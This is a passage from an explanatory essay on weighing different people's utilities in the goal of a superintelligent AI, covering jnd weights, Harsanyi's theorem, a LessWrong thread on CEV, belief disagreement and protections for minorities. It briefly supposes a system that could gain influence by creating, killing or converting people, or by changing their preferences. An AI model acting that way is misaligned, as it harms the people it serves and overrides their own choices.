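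Their main condition, called Consistency, concerns changes that affect only one person. Society prefers such a change exactly when that person does. Suppose we raise Ana's utility by exactly one threshold. She would notice any larger change, and so would society. Neither would notice a smaller one. The change must therefore be worth exactly one threshold on society's scale, and the same is true of Ben. If Ana gains k steps and Ben gains m, society gains k + m. For outcomes that are whole numbers of steps apart, society's utility is

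u₀ = c + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ)uᵢ,

where δ₀ is society's threshold, δᵢ is person i's and c is a constant. This is a weighted sum, and people with smaller thresholds have larger weights. It compares gains and losses but not levels, so it cannot support a rule that favours whoever is worst off.

Suppose Ana can notice 20 steps between Z and W, and Ben can notice 40 between Z and X. If the steps are evenly spaced along their utility scales, λ is 2. In a move from W to X, Ana loses 11 steps and Ben gains 20, so X has the higher total. That spacing is an extra assumption, though, because Ben's 0.5 for W came from gambles and may partly reflect how he feels about risk. If W is 30 noticeable steps above Z for him, he gains only 10 steps from the move, and W has the higher total even though he notices twice as many steps as Ana overall.

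Whether Ben should have double weight depends on why he notices more. Argenziano and Gilboa defend the rule with cases in which the person who notices more also has the greater need. A disabled driver notices every hundred metres between the parking space and the door, while a healthy driver may not. Someone who is starving notices ten cents' worth of bread, while someone who consumes $500 worth of goods a day doesn't notice an extra dollar's worth.

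Argenziano and Gilboa also discuss a case against the rule. A connoisseur can detect many steps between a fine wine and an ordinary one, and a layperson can detect hardly any, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle, even though he may have developed his palate only because he was rich enough to practise. They answer that the layperson could learn too. In their two-period model, drinking good wine now increases the number of steps a person can notice later, so it can be worth giving her some that would otherwise go to the connoisseur. A person whose senses are permanently dull still gets less, because she can't learn.

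People can also notice a difference without caring much about it. Ben might distinguish forty levels of comfort and hardly mind which one he gets, while each of Ana's twenty steps takes her closer to agony. A superintelligence could even give some people more weight by sharpening their senses, or give others less by dulling theirs. The unit also depends on how we define a noticeable difference. If Ana's and Ben's errors follow different patterns, the ratio of their steps could change when we require 90 per cent accuracy instead of 75.

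The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had derived Edgeworth's rule in 1975 from a different condition, that society should prefer a change if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody prefers to avoid it. With two people, a gain that Ana just notices then outweighs a loss that Ben just fails to notice, and the same holds if Ana and Ben swap places. Since the unnoticed losses can be arbitrarily close to a full step, a step for Ana must count the same as a step for Ben. Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's condition would justify taking a cent from Ben whenever he won't notice, which feels like deception and may become noticeable in the long run.

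Consistency avoids that result because it applies only when nobody else's situation changes. But it still makes society indifferent to a loss that Ana doesn't notice. A system that made decisions one at a time could take a great deal from her in unnoticeable amounts without ever choosing something that society ranks lower. If we drop the indifference requirement and require only that society prefers what the affected person prefers, Ben's steps could count for more than Ana's, and the rule wouldn't have to be a sum. Psychologists can count the steps, but the principle that Argenziano and Gilboa call "one person, one jnd" is a moral assumption.

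### Brains, behaviour and questionnaires

Other measurements need the same kind of assumption, one that links readings to amounts of well-being across people. Suppose Ana and Ben rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Ana would answer 3 under Z and 8 under W, and Ben 4 under Z and 8 under X. If a point means the same for both, Ben's range is 4 points to Ana's 5, so λ is 0.8 and W wins. If Ben is sparing with high numbers, so that one of his points is worth 1.5 of Ana's, λ is 1.2 and X wins. We could ask both to rate the same imaginary life to see how they use the scale, but this works only if that life seems equally good to both.

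Pivato describes other problems with self-reports. Long-term satisfaction differs from momentary happiness, and both change as people get used to their circumstances or compare themselves with different neighbours. A slave who has adapted to his condition might report a higher score than a spoiled millionaire who pities himself. Even if both answers are accurate, many people would deny that the slave is better off.

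Evidence from behaviour has its own distortions. Economists often measure the strength of a preference by what a person would pay. Pivato (2009) points out in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that this favours the rich, to whom a dollar usually matters less. Health, education and length of life are easier to compare between people, but the specifier must combine them into one index and justify using it for people with very different goals.

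A brain scan would also need interpretation. To use one to compare people's pain, we have to assume that the same brain activity feels the same in different people, and we need a further assumption about how much worse the pain is when the activity doubles.

Memory may provide a partial check. People judge whether they enjoy the piano more than they did as teenagers, and they choose therapy or education partly for the sake of the person they will become. Pivato argues that these judgments compare different minds, so people must have some ability to make such comparisons. If each person can compare herself accurately with people whose minds are similar to hers, he shows how to link those comparisons into a chain from Ana to Ben. The comparisons must meet consistency conditions, or two chains through different people might give different answers. Small errors could also add up over a long chain.

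### What complete knowledge of brains would leave open

A superintelligence with complete knowledge of every brain could resolve much of Robbins's doubt. It could count noticeable steps, find out whether Ben is sparing with high numbers, and see whether his pain and Ana's depend on the same mechanisms. If their brains were in exactly the same state, few people would deny that they felt the same.

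Real brains differ, though, and a complete physical description of them doesn't include a rate for converting one person's utility into another's. If Ben's pain involves twice as many active neurons as Ana's, the system still needs a principle for deciding whether Ben hurts twice as much. A good theory of consciousness might supply one, but researchers would have to test it against people's reports, and each person can report only her own experience.

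Other questions would remain even if we knew exactly what everyone feels. The specifier must decide whether to count feelings, satisfied preferences or noticeable steps, and whether to accept the contented slave's view of his life. She must also decide whether equal gains matter equally whoever receives them. Brain data can show what follows from each answer, but choosing between them is a value judgement.

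Comparisons between minds do help with a system that can change people's preferences. Pivato argues that we should decide whether to make such a change by comparing how well off the person is before and after it, rather than by relying on either the earlier or the later preferences. Suppose the system makes Ben like W as much as he likes X, so that W has a utility of 1 on his new scale. The change may also have left him feeling everything faintly. If so, W might be worth 0.4 on his old scale instead of 0.5. At λ = 1, the total for W would then fall from 1.5 to 1.4, so the change would be no improvement.

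### Deciding with a rough exchange rate

All of these methods are more likely to give a range for λ than a single number. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that a range can be enough. He asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, and we can answer no without a precise exchange rate. Pivato adds that rough comparisons can settle many real policy questions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

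Under Sen's partial comparability, one option ranks above another if its weighted sum is higher at every exchange rate we consider possible. If the order changes within that range, the two options remain unranked. For Ana and Ben, W's weighted sum minus X's is (1 − a) − 0.5λ, where a is Ana's utility for X.

| Ana's utility for X | Exchange rate λ | Lead of W over X | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.9 to 1.05 | 0.025 to 0.10 | W |
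| 0.45 | 0.9 to 1.3 | −0.10 to 0.10 | Undecided |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.9 to 1.05 | −0.125 to 0.25 | Undecided |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.75 | 0.025 to 0.40 | W |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 1.5 to 2 | −0.60 to −0.05 | X |

W wins under the first range because the whole range is below 1.1, but widening it to 1.3 leaves the choice open. When Ana's utility for X is also indefinite, the choice is settled only at rates below 0.8 or above 1.4, as before, so even the narrow range leaves it open. Better evidence about λ may therefore help little until Ana's preferences are more definite. W still ranks above Y and Z in all five rows.

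Pivato's *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2010) gives a reason to accept the rankings this method does produce. Pivato treats a person's mind and circumstances together as one state, and assumes that we can rank some of these states, and gambles between them, but not all. He requires society's ranking to meet a Pareto condition and a version of the independence condition for gambles, and to stay the same if people exchange complete states, minds included. He proves that every ranking that meets these requirements agrees with the approximate sum wherever the sum can rank the options.

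Since exchanging states makes no difference, society is indifferent between W and a lottery that assigns W's two states to the two people at random. In that lottery, each person has an even chance of being Ana in W or Ben in W. We can replace X with a similar lottery. If the even chance under W is better than the even chance under X, W's lottery is better for both people, so society must prefer W. Anyone who rejects the independence condition for society can reject this conclusion.

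How to handle an undecided pair depends on why it is undecided. Pivato distinguishes between the possibility that there may be a true exchange rate that we don't know and the possibility that there may be no fact about which of two people is better off unless the difference is large. If there is a true rate, brain data could narrow the range, and the system could meanwhile assign probabilities to the possible rates.

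Averaging over those rates brings back the problem of units. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.3. In Ana's units, W leads by 0.10 at the first rate and trails by 0.10 at the second, so the plans tie on average. In Ben's units, the lead is 0.111 and the deficit is 0.077, so W is ahead on average. The specifier needs a unit that is independent of both people for the average to be meaningful. If there is no true rate, brain data cannot determine how W and X rank, and the system must choose between them on other grounds.

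## Adding up utilities: Harsanyi's theorem and its limits

Most of the calculations so far have added Ana's utility to λ times Ben's and then argued about the size of λ. A specifier could also multiply utilities, or look only at whoever does worst, so she needs a reason to add them. The best-known reason is the theorem that Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns a planner, who could be a government, a moral judge or an AI system. If each person and the planner maximise expected utility, and the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is, then the planner's utility S for any gamble p is a weighted sum,

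S(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where Uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility, the weights aᵢ are the same for every gamble, and b is a constant.

### A proof with Ana's and Ben's plans

The four plans show why this is true. We can set the planner's utility for Z at 0. A move from Z to Y affects only Ben, who gains half a unit, so we write the planner's utility for Y as 0.5β. A move from Y to W affects only Ana, who gains one unit. We write the planner's gain from that move as α, so its utility for W is α + 0.5β. So far α and β are only names for the planner's own values and could be any numbers. The planner's utility for X, however, follows from the other three.

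Consider a coin toss between X and Z. Ana's expected utility is half of 0.45, or 0.225, and Ben's is 0.5. Now consider a gamble with a 22.5 per cent chance of W and a 77.5 per cent chance of Y. Ana's expected utility is again 0.225, and Ben gets 0.5 whichever plan comes up. Both people are indifferent between the two gambles, so the planner must be indifferent as well:

0.5·S(X) = 0.225·(α + 0.5β) + 0.775·(0.5β) = 0.225α + 0.5β.

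Doubling both sides gives S(X) = 0.45α + β, which is α times Ana's utility for X plus β times Ben's. The other three plans fit the same formula. If α is positive, dividing by it turns the planner's utilities into the weighted sums with λ = β/α.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a version that works for any pair of benefits. In one coin toss, either Ana and Ben both get their benefits or neither does. In another, only one of them does, and the coin decides which. Each person has an even chance of benefiting in both tosses, so the planner is indifferent between them. The value of helping both must therefore equal the value of helping Ana alone plus the value of helping Ben alone. Someone who cares about equality might object, because the second toss always leaves one person ahead.

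Their proof assumes that any outcome for Ana can occur together with any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi relied on the same assumption but did not state it until 1992. By then, others had proved the theorem without it.

### The argument that an AI system must add utilities

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the theorem to argue that even people who dislike adding utilities should accept it when designing an AI system, because under any other rule the system could make a choice that is bad for everyone in the population.

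Suppose a system maximises the expected value of the lowest utility, with λ = 1 and Z as the zero for both people. It can choose a plan that gives Ana and Ben 0.6 each, or a coin toss between W and X. Both prefer the toss, which has an expected utility of 0.725 for Ana and 0.75 for Ben. But the lowest utility is 0.5 under W and 0.45 under X, an average of 0.475, so the system picks the plan that gives them 0.6 each. The post makes a similar case against adding a separate term for equality to the system's goal. Its author thinks that equality matters only because people dislike risk, which their utility functions already reflect.

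The post replaces Harsanyi's premise about indifference with the Pareto condition, applied to gambles, and assumes that everyone ranks at least one pair of options the same way. These assumptions exclude an AI system with values of its own. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but the system prefers A. We can mix B with a tiny chance of something everyone likes, and A with the same chance of something everyone likes less. Everyone now prefers the altered B, but if the chance is small enough, the system still prefers the altered A.

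Readers replied that a theorem only persuades people who accept its premises, and that the post had left some unstated. The most important was that the population and its preferences are fixed. If either can change, people can gain influence by creating others who agree with them, or by killing or converting those who don't, and the system could do the same. The author added the premise to the post and suggested counting everyone alive when the superintelligence appears. A reader answered that this would still reward people for changing the population beforehand. The theorem takes the list of people as given, so it can't help decide who should be on it.

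Another reader questioned whether the system should maximise expected utility at all. If six people want one slice of pie, rolling a die seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them. But an expected utility maximiser never prefers a gamble to all of its possible outcomes. The reader concluded that most aggregation rules reject the expected utility premise rather than the unanimity premise, and that this is not necessarily bad.

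The author gave an argument that does not need the premise. In it, one person assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 4 to outcomes A, B and C, and another assigns 4, 1 and 0. The system is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or between B and C. A rule that maximizes the lowest utility picks B in both cases, so each person's expected utility is 1. A rule that maximizes the sum picks A in the first case and C in the second, so each person's expected utility is 2. Before they know which choice the system will face, both people would therefore prefer that it maximize the sum.

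That is a strong objection to applying the lowest-utility rule to one decision at a time. It is a weaker objection to a system that compares whole policies by the lowest expected utility, because such a system would also pick A in one case and C in the other.

### What the theorem leaves open about weights

The premise about indifference allows negative weights, so a planner could rank plans by Ana's utility minus Ben's. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out the effects of two stronger premises. If the planner must rank one gamble at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight can be negative. If the planner must also prefer one gamble to another whenever somebody does and nobody ranks it lower, every weight must be positive.

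A weight of zero therefore satisfies the weaker condition. With λ at 0, the planner does whatever Ana wants, and because Ana shares any unanimous preference, the planner never goes against one. The LessWrong author agreed when a reader pointed out that making any one person a dictator satisfies the premises. The stronger condition excludes a λ of zero but allows a λ of one millionth.

Pivato adds that a planner's weights are unique, apart from a common multiplier, if each person has some choice that matters only to them. Only Ana cares about the choice between W and Y, and only Ben cares about the choice between Y and Z. But this only lets us work out λ from preferences the planner already has. A planner who prefers X to W must have a λ above 1.1, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer X to W in the first place.

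Harsanyi's theorem covers one set of preferences at a time, so the weights could also change whenever people's preferences do. If Ana's utility for X rose from 0.45 to 0.6, the planner could switch from a λ of 1.2 to one of 0.3 without violating any premise. Mongin and Pivato (2018) note in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that Harsanyi recognised this in 1955. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proved a version that covers many possible sets of preferences together. In such a framework, the weights can stay the same whatever people want.

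Equal weights on utilities can also produce unequal treatment. Suppose Ana cares only about her own comfort, while Ben cares equally about hers and his, so that his utility is the average of the two. The sum of their utilities then gives Ana's comfort a weight of 1.5 and Ben's a weight of 0.5, so Ben's concern for Ana makes her comfort count three times as much as his.

Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem involves comparisons between people. Broome held that it presupposes them, while Richard Jeffrey held that we can derive them from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reject both views, because the terms in the sum are the planner's own valuations of changes in Ana's and Ben's lives. Nebel describes Broome's suggestion that when we judge whose benefit counts for more, we are also determining whose benefit is greater. If so, a specifier cannot measure Ana's and Ben's gains first and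 then set λ to match.

### Whether gambles measure welfare

Harsanyi presented his theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest total welfare. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the utilities in the theorem come from choices between gambles and need not measure how well anyone's life goes. Weymark (1991) took up the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, and most economists who work on the subject came to accept it.

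Suppose we could measure welfare directly, on one scale for both people. Ana's utilities match her welfare, but Ben is averse to risk, and his utility is the square root of his welfare. His utility of 0.5 for W corresponds to a welfare of 0.25. At λ = 1, W has the higher total utility, 1.5 to 1.45, but X has the higher total welfare, 1.45 to 1.25.

Choices between gambles do not show which sum to use. Mongin and Pivato consider someone who prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Her utility function must then rise more between $0 and $500 than between $500 and $1,000. This only restates her choice and does not show that the first $500 does her more good than the second, since she might have chosen the certain $500 because she dislikes risk.

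If everyone's utility were the square root of their welfare, Harsanyi's rule would favour the worse off, a kind of view philosophers call prioritarianism. Two people with 5 units of welfare each have the same total welfare as one person with 10 and another with 0, but their total utility is 4.47 rather than 3.16. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk still think the theorem is important, because it links the right attitude to risk within one life to the right attitude to inequality between lives.

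A defender can get from the theorem to utilitarianism by adopting what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it gives her more expected welfare. This is hard to believe at first, because it implies that an even chance of doubling her welfare or losing all of it is as good for her as keeping what she has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument. If it makes no difference which person has which level of welfare, the theorem's premises imply that everyone's utility depends on welfare in the same way, so one attitude to risk is correct for everyone. Risk neutrality then looks like the least arbitrary candidate. But people's attitudes to risk differ, and a specifier who set out to follow their preferences has little standing to call all but one of those attitudes mistaken.

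In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves argues that the objection assumes a quantity that may not exist. Calling one box "twice the size" of another could mean that it has twice the side length, surface area or volume. Greaves thinks that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory, and that Harsanyi used gambles to make it precise. On this account, no earlier scale existed on which W gave Ben 0.25, and the dispute is about what "well-being" means.

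There are other ways to make welfare precise. We could ask how many years in one condition are as good as a single year in another, which assumes that the value of years adds up. Or we could ask which of two exchanges would be better for a person. If one method puts W at 0.5 for Ben and another puts it at 0.25, the system may choose different plans, and that difference matters to Ana and Ben even if it comes from how we define "welfare".

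Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They say the critics have shown only that these utilities might not measure welfare, and that extra assumptions, each needing its own defence, could establish that they do. A specifier who wants to combine preferences can add utilities without settling this, but she cannot then defend λ = 1 by claiming that it gives equal weight to equal gains in welfare.

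### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Suppose Ana and Ben both want a single prize, worth 1 to whoever gets it. Ana thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 90 per cent, and Ben thinks it is 10 per cent. If the system bases the award on the weather, giving the prize to Ana if it rains and to Ben if it doesn't, each expects 0.9. Each would expect only 0.5 from a fair coin toss, so both prefer the bet on the weather.

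A system that weights Ana and Ben equally and uses its own estimate of the weather would value the bet and the coin equally. If it puts the chance of rain at p, Ana's chance of the prize is p and Ben's is 1 − p, so the total is 1 for any p, the same as for the coin. If placing the bet used up a tenth of the prize, the total would fall to 0.9 and the system would reject the bet, although Ana and Ben would each still expect 0.81.

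Mongin (1995) proved in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* that, in general, no choice of weights and estimate solves the problem. He used Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, in which an agent's choices reveal both a utility function and a set of probabilities. Mongin required each person and the planner to satisfy Savage's conditions, so the planner must have a single estimate of the chance of rain and a single utility function that applies whatever the weather.

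Respecting unanimity still leads to a weighted sum of expected utilities, but each person's expected utility now uses that person's own probabilities. Let α and β be the weights on Ana and Ben, and suppose the system can also withhold the prize.

| Weather | Value of giving Ana the prize | Value of giving Ben the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.9α | 0.1β |
| Dry | 0.1α | 0.9β |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives an exchange rate of β/(9α) in the rain and 9β/α in dry weather, which is 81 times as high. A planner with one utility function has one exchange rate, so either α or β must be zero, which makes one person a dictator. The stronger Pareto condition also rules out zero weights, so there is no solution.

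Mongin's proof for larger populations excludes preferences or beliefs that are too closely related, and he notes that other solutions may exist without that restriction. The problem also disappears if people share probabilities, because Harsanyi's theorem then applies, or if they share utilities, because the planner can then use a weighted average of their probabilities.

### Weights that shift towards the better forecaster

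A specifier who wants to respect every unanimous preference can give up the single exchange rate. In 2017 the AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out what a machine must do if it serves two people with different beliefs and no other policy is better for both by their own lights. After an observation o, it maximises

w_A·P_A(o)·E_A[U_A | o] + w_B·P_B(o)·E_B[U_B | o].

Here w_A is Ana's starting weight, P_A(o) is the probability she gave to the observation beforehand, and E_A[U_A | o] is her expected utility, by her own beliefs, after seeing it. Ben's terms are defined the same way. With equal starting weights, rain shifts the balance to 0.9 against 0.1 in Ana's favour, so she gets the prize. Dry weather shifts it equally far towards Ben, so he gets it. The machine therefore carries out the bet they both wanted.

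The same rule settles the choice between W and X. After rain, λ is 1/9 and the system picks W; after dry weather, λ is 9 and it picks X. Before the weather is known, Ana's expected utility is 0.945 and Ben's is 0.95, compared with 0.725 and 0.75 if a coin toss decided between the plans.

In 2018 Nishant Desai, Critch and Stuart Russell developed this approach for machines that make a series of decisions, and called it negotiable reinforcement learning. They also built a simple agent of this kind and studied its behaviour in a small test environment.

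The shifts multiply over time. If Ana and Ben repeat their forecasts every day and never learn from the results, ten rainy days in a row leave Ana with about 3.5 billion times Ben's weight. People who learn from experience would come to make similar predictions, so the weights would move more slowly. But a superintelligence would make an enormous number of observations, and its goal could still end up serving almost only the people whose initial beliefs happened to fit those observations best.

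Ben's loss of influence would not depend on how much he needs or how strongly he cares. People with little education could lose most of their influence because they were badly informed. Ben also accepted the arrangement only because he expected to win. After several days of rain he would want to renegotiate, and a system that kept to the original policy would not let him.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

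*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues that the mistake is to give such agreements any weight. A planner needs a reason to rank one option above another, and Mongin thinks people's preferences alone are not enough, because their reasons for those preferences matter too. He calls unanimity spurious when people prefer the same option for different reasons, and he thinks a planner has no duty to respect it. Unanimity can be spurious even if Ana and Ben each reasoned well from the evidence they had.

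The bet on the weather shows why this view is attractive. Ana and Ben each expect 0.9, but there is only one prize, so their true chances of getting it add up to 1 whatever the chance of rain. If the chance of rain is 50 per cent, the bet is no better for either of them than the coin. If it is 90 per cent, Ben has accepted a 10 per cent chance of the prize when the coin would have given him 50 per cent.

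A planner can respect some unanimous preferences without respecting this one. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler applied the Pareto condition only to choices that depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. They showed that a coherent planner can satisfy this restricted condition by using a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities. The condition does not cover the bet on the weather, because Ana and Ben disagree about the chance of rain.

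The LessWrong author proposed ignoring people's mistaken probabilities. A superintelligence could estimate the chance of rain better than anyone, and the Pareto condition could refer to what people would want if they knew what it knows. This removes the problem when people disagree because they lack evidence. A reader doubted that this explains every disagreement, since people might start from different assumptions and still disagree after seeing the same evidence. The system would then have to favour some people's assumptions over others'.

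In another exchange in the thread, a reader asked whether CEV is altruism or a form of cooperation and bargaining, a distinction that may explain why people react differently to these cases. An altruistic planner has no reason to arrange a bet that can't benefit both people. But if the system's goal is an agreement between people who could otherwise obstruct the project, the relevant gain is the one each person expects when they sign. Ana and Ben would both accept the bet on the weather, and either might refuse a system that overruled their beliefs.

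## Protecting minorities with non-linear rules

A weighted sum can respect every unanimous preference and still leave a minority very badly off. Suppose a system must choose between two plans for 100 people. Plan A gives 60 of them a utility of 1 and the other 40 a utility of 0, the bottom of their scales. Plan B gives the 60 people 0.55 each and the 40 people 0.6 each. If everyone has equal weight, A scores 60 and B scores 57, so a system that adds utilities picks A.

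A linear rule would protect these 40 people, by choosing B, if it weighted their utility more than 1.125 times as heavily as everyone else's. But its weights are fixed, and the next plan may sacrifice a different 40. The specifier seems to need a rule that gives more weight to whoever is doing badly. Adding the square roots of people's utilities does this. A still scores 60, because 0 and 1 are their own square roots, but B now scores 75.5.

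### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described an extreme version of the problem. A utility monster gains so much more from resources than anyone else that maximising total utility would give it everything. Suppose 100 people each have a utility of 0.6, and a monster's utility would rise from 0 to 100 if theirs all fell to 0. Total utility would rise, because the monster would gain 100 and the others would lose 60. If the rule is to add the square roots of the utilities instead, the monster gains only 10 and the others lose 77.5, so the total falls. The total would increase only if the monster's utility rose above 6,000.

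Square roots have no upper limit, so a monster with high enough utility still outweighs everyone else. A function with an upper limit prevents this. If we add up u/(1 + u) instead, where u is each person's utility, the monster can never contribute more than 1. Each person who falls from 0.6 to 0 lowers the total by 0.375, so three such losses outweigh any gain to the monster.

A reader of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* raised the utility monster as an objection to adding utilities. The post's author replied that we can multiply the monster's utility function by a small coefficient. Range normalisation does this automatically, so monsters are a problem only if the specifier wants everyone's gains to count at their full size. But rescaling doesn't help the 40 people under plan A, because their scales already run from 0 to 1.

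### Priority for the worse off

A prioritarian rule ranks plans by

φ(u₁) + φ(u₂) + … + φ(uₙ),

where φ is the same function for everyone, rises with utility and becomes flatter as it rises. Its slope is the weight on a small gain. For the square root, the slope halves when utility quadruples, so a small gain for someone at 0.25 counts twice as much as the same gain for someone at 1.

The square-root rule needs a shared zero as well as a common unit, as with Ana and Ben. It must make sense to say that one person in one situation is twice as well off as another person in another, a kind of statement that Epstein and Segal (1992) describe in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. The 40 people's protection depends on where the zero is, because adding 10 to everyone's utility makes the rule favour A by 325.5 to 325.1. The function u/(1 + u) also needs a fixed unit, because its ranking can change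 if we double everyone's numbers.

Maximin and leximin, which need only comparisons of levels, pick B by 0.55 to 0. They go much further than prioritarian rules. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne point out in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* that leximin favours even a very small benefit to a worse-off person over very large benefits to many better-off people.

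### How many small gains justify one ruined life

*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025) quotes a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A man named Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should not wait for the match to end, no matter how many people are watching.

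In the test case, one person falls from 0.9 to a very low level so that each of many others rises from 0.50 to 0.51. The table gives the smallest number of beneficiaries for which each rule accepts such a trade.

| What the rule adds up or compares | The person falls to 0 | The person falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 91 | 90 |
| Square roots | 135 | 121 |
| Logarithms | Never accepts | 228 |
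| −1/u | Never accepts | 2,522 |
| Lowest utility (maximin, leximin) | Never accepts | Never accepts |

Taking square roots raises the number of viewers needed to justify the person's loss by about half, which is very little protection against a World Cup audience. Adding logarithms ranks plans the same way as multiplying utilities. It rules out a fall to exactly 0, but 228 viewers are enough to justify a fall to 0.01. A steeper function raises the number further. But as long as the person's loss is finite on the transformed scale, some number of beneficiaries outweighs it, and a superintelligence would be choosing for billions of people.

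Only the rules in the last row reject the trade in both cases, but they require sacrifices that are just as extreme. If one person is at 0.1 and everyone else is at 0.9, maximin would lower everyone else to 0.2 to raise that person to 0.101.

Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, show that there is limited room for a rule between these extremes. They assume that a rule must not impose a large sacrifice on the worst off for tiny gains to any number of well-off people. They also assume replication invariance, which means that the ranking of two plans stays the same if we replace each person with the same number of copies. Together with standard conditions on efficiency and equality, these assumptions lead to maximin.

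To see why, suppose a rule always lets a badly off person gain 0.2 if each well-off person loses 0.001, however many well-off people there are. Take a group with one person at 0.1 and nine at 0.9, and copy it a million times. The rule allows one of the million badly off people to gain 0.2 while each of the nine million well-off people loses 0.001. Sharing that gain equally among the badly off reduces inequality without changing the total, so it should not make things worse. Each badly off person has then gained 0.0000002. After 400 rounds, each badly off person has gained 0.00008 and each well-off person has lost 0.4. By replication invariance, the rule must allow the same change in the original group, so nine people fall from 0.9 to 0.5 to raise one person from 0.1 to 0.10008.

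To avoid this, a specifier could give up replication invariance. Sakamoto reports Fleurbaey and Tungodden's example of such a rule, the geometric Gini ordering, which weights people by rank. The worst-off person might have a weight of 1, the next 0.9, the next 0.81 and so on. These weights never add up to more than 10, and this version rejects the sacrifice in the table for a crowd of any size. But it gives most people almost no weight. In a population of a million, the 999,900 people outside the worst-off hundred together have less than 0.03 per cent of the worst-off person's weight. The rule would reject a change that gave each of them half a unit but took a thousandth of a unit from the worst-off person. Sakamoto objects that rules of this family protect minorities too much.

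Sakamoto's alternative requires that a small loss to one person should not block large gains for some fixed share of the population. He proves that this requirement is compatible with protecting the worst off from large sacrifices, but that it would not be if it used a fixed number of people instead. With a fixed number, a system could help poor people one at a time, each time imposing a tiny loss on all the rich. It could then take the help back in small amounts, each in exchange for a large gain to a different group of the rich. The rule would permit every step, and with enough people on both sides, everyone would end up worse off. Using a fixed share avoids this contradiction, but the result can then depend on people the change doesn't affect. If the share is 10 per cent, 500 million beneficiaries are enough in a population of four billion, but they might not be if there are another four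 billion people who are unaffected.

### When everyone wants the gamble

Protecting minorities this way has another drawback. When plans involve risk, the system may reject an option that everyone prefers. For example, a fair coin flip will give either Ana or Ben a utility of 1 and the other 0, while the alternative gives both of them 0.45 for certain. Both prefer the coin flip because each expects 0.5 from it. But the sum of square roots is 1 however the coin lands and 1.34 for the certain option, so a system that maximises the expected sum of square roots overrules them both. The same thing happens with the 100 people. If a fair draw decided who would be among the 40, everyone would expect 0.6 from plan A and 0.57 from plan B, but the system would still choose B.

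Harsanyi's theorem implies that a non-linear rule that maximises expected value can't avoid some conflict of this kind. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) gives a reason to side with the system. An adviser who judged final outcomes as the system does, and who knew how the coin would land, would advise against the coin in either case, because both results are worse on that view than 0.45 each. Since her advice is the same either way, the system can follow it without knowing the result.

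That defence works less well if the coin gives both people 1 or both people 0. No inequality can arise, and both still prefer the coin to a certain 0.45. The expected sum of square roots is again 1 against 1.34, so the system rejects the coin only because it is more cautious than Ana and Ben are. Fleurbaey considers this hard to justify. He proposes converting each outcome into its equally distributed equivalent, the utility that would be just as good if everyone had it, and maximising the expected value of that equivalent. For square roots, the equivalent is the square of the average root. The coin is then worth 0.5 if Ana and Ben win or lose together, so the system prefers it to 0.45, but it is worth 0.25 if one wins and the other loses, so the system rejects it. Fleurbaey shows that only rules of this general form meet his requirements that a rule respect unanimous preferences when risk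 creates no inequality and never choose an option that is certain to turn out worse.

His rule often cannot evaluate one group separately from everyone else, which he acknowledges is a practical drawback. Suppose a third person has a utility of 0.5 whatever happens, perhaps because she died long ago. If we include her, the coin on which Ana and Ben win or lose together is worth 0.435 and the certain option 0.466, so the decision reverses. A superintelligence that used this rule would need to know how well dead people's lives had gone, even to make decisions that don't affect them.

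### Keeping to the result of the coin

The specifier could instead apply the square root to people's expected utilities. The coin flip that only one of Ana and Ben can win then scores 2√0.5, or 1.41, which is higher than the alternative's 1.34, so they get the gamble they both want.

In 1967, Peter Diamond gave the classic argument for caring about expected utilities. As Epstein and Segal retell it, a government must give one indivisible good to one of two identical citizens. As with the slice of pie, many people think tossing a coin is better than giving the good to one of them outright, but a sum of utilities ranks the two policies equally.

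Once the coin lands, though, honouring the result no longer scores highest. If Ana wins, letting her keep the prize has a square-root score of 1, while giving both people 0.45 scores 1.34 and tossing the coin again scores 1.41. A system that re-evaluates its options after each toss would either cancel the prize or keep tossing for ever.

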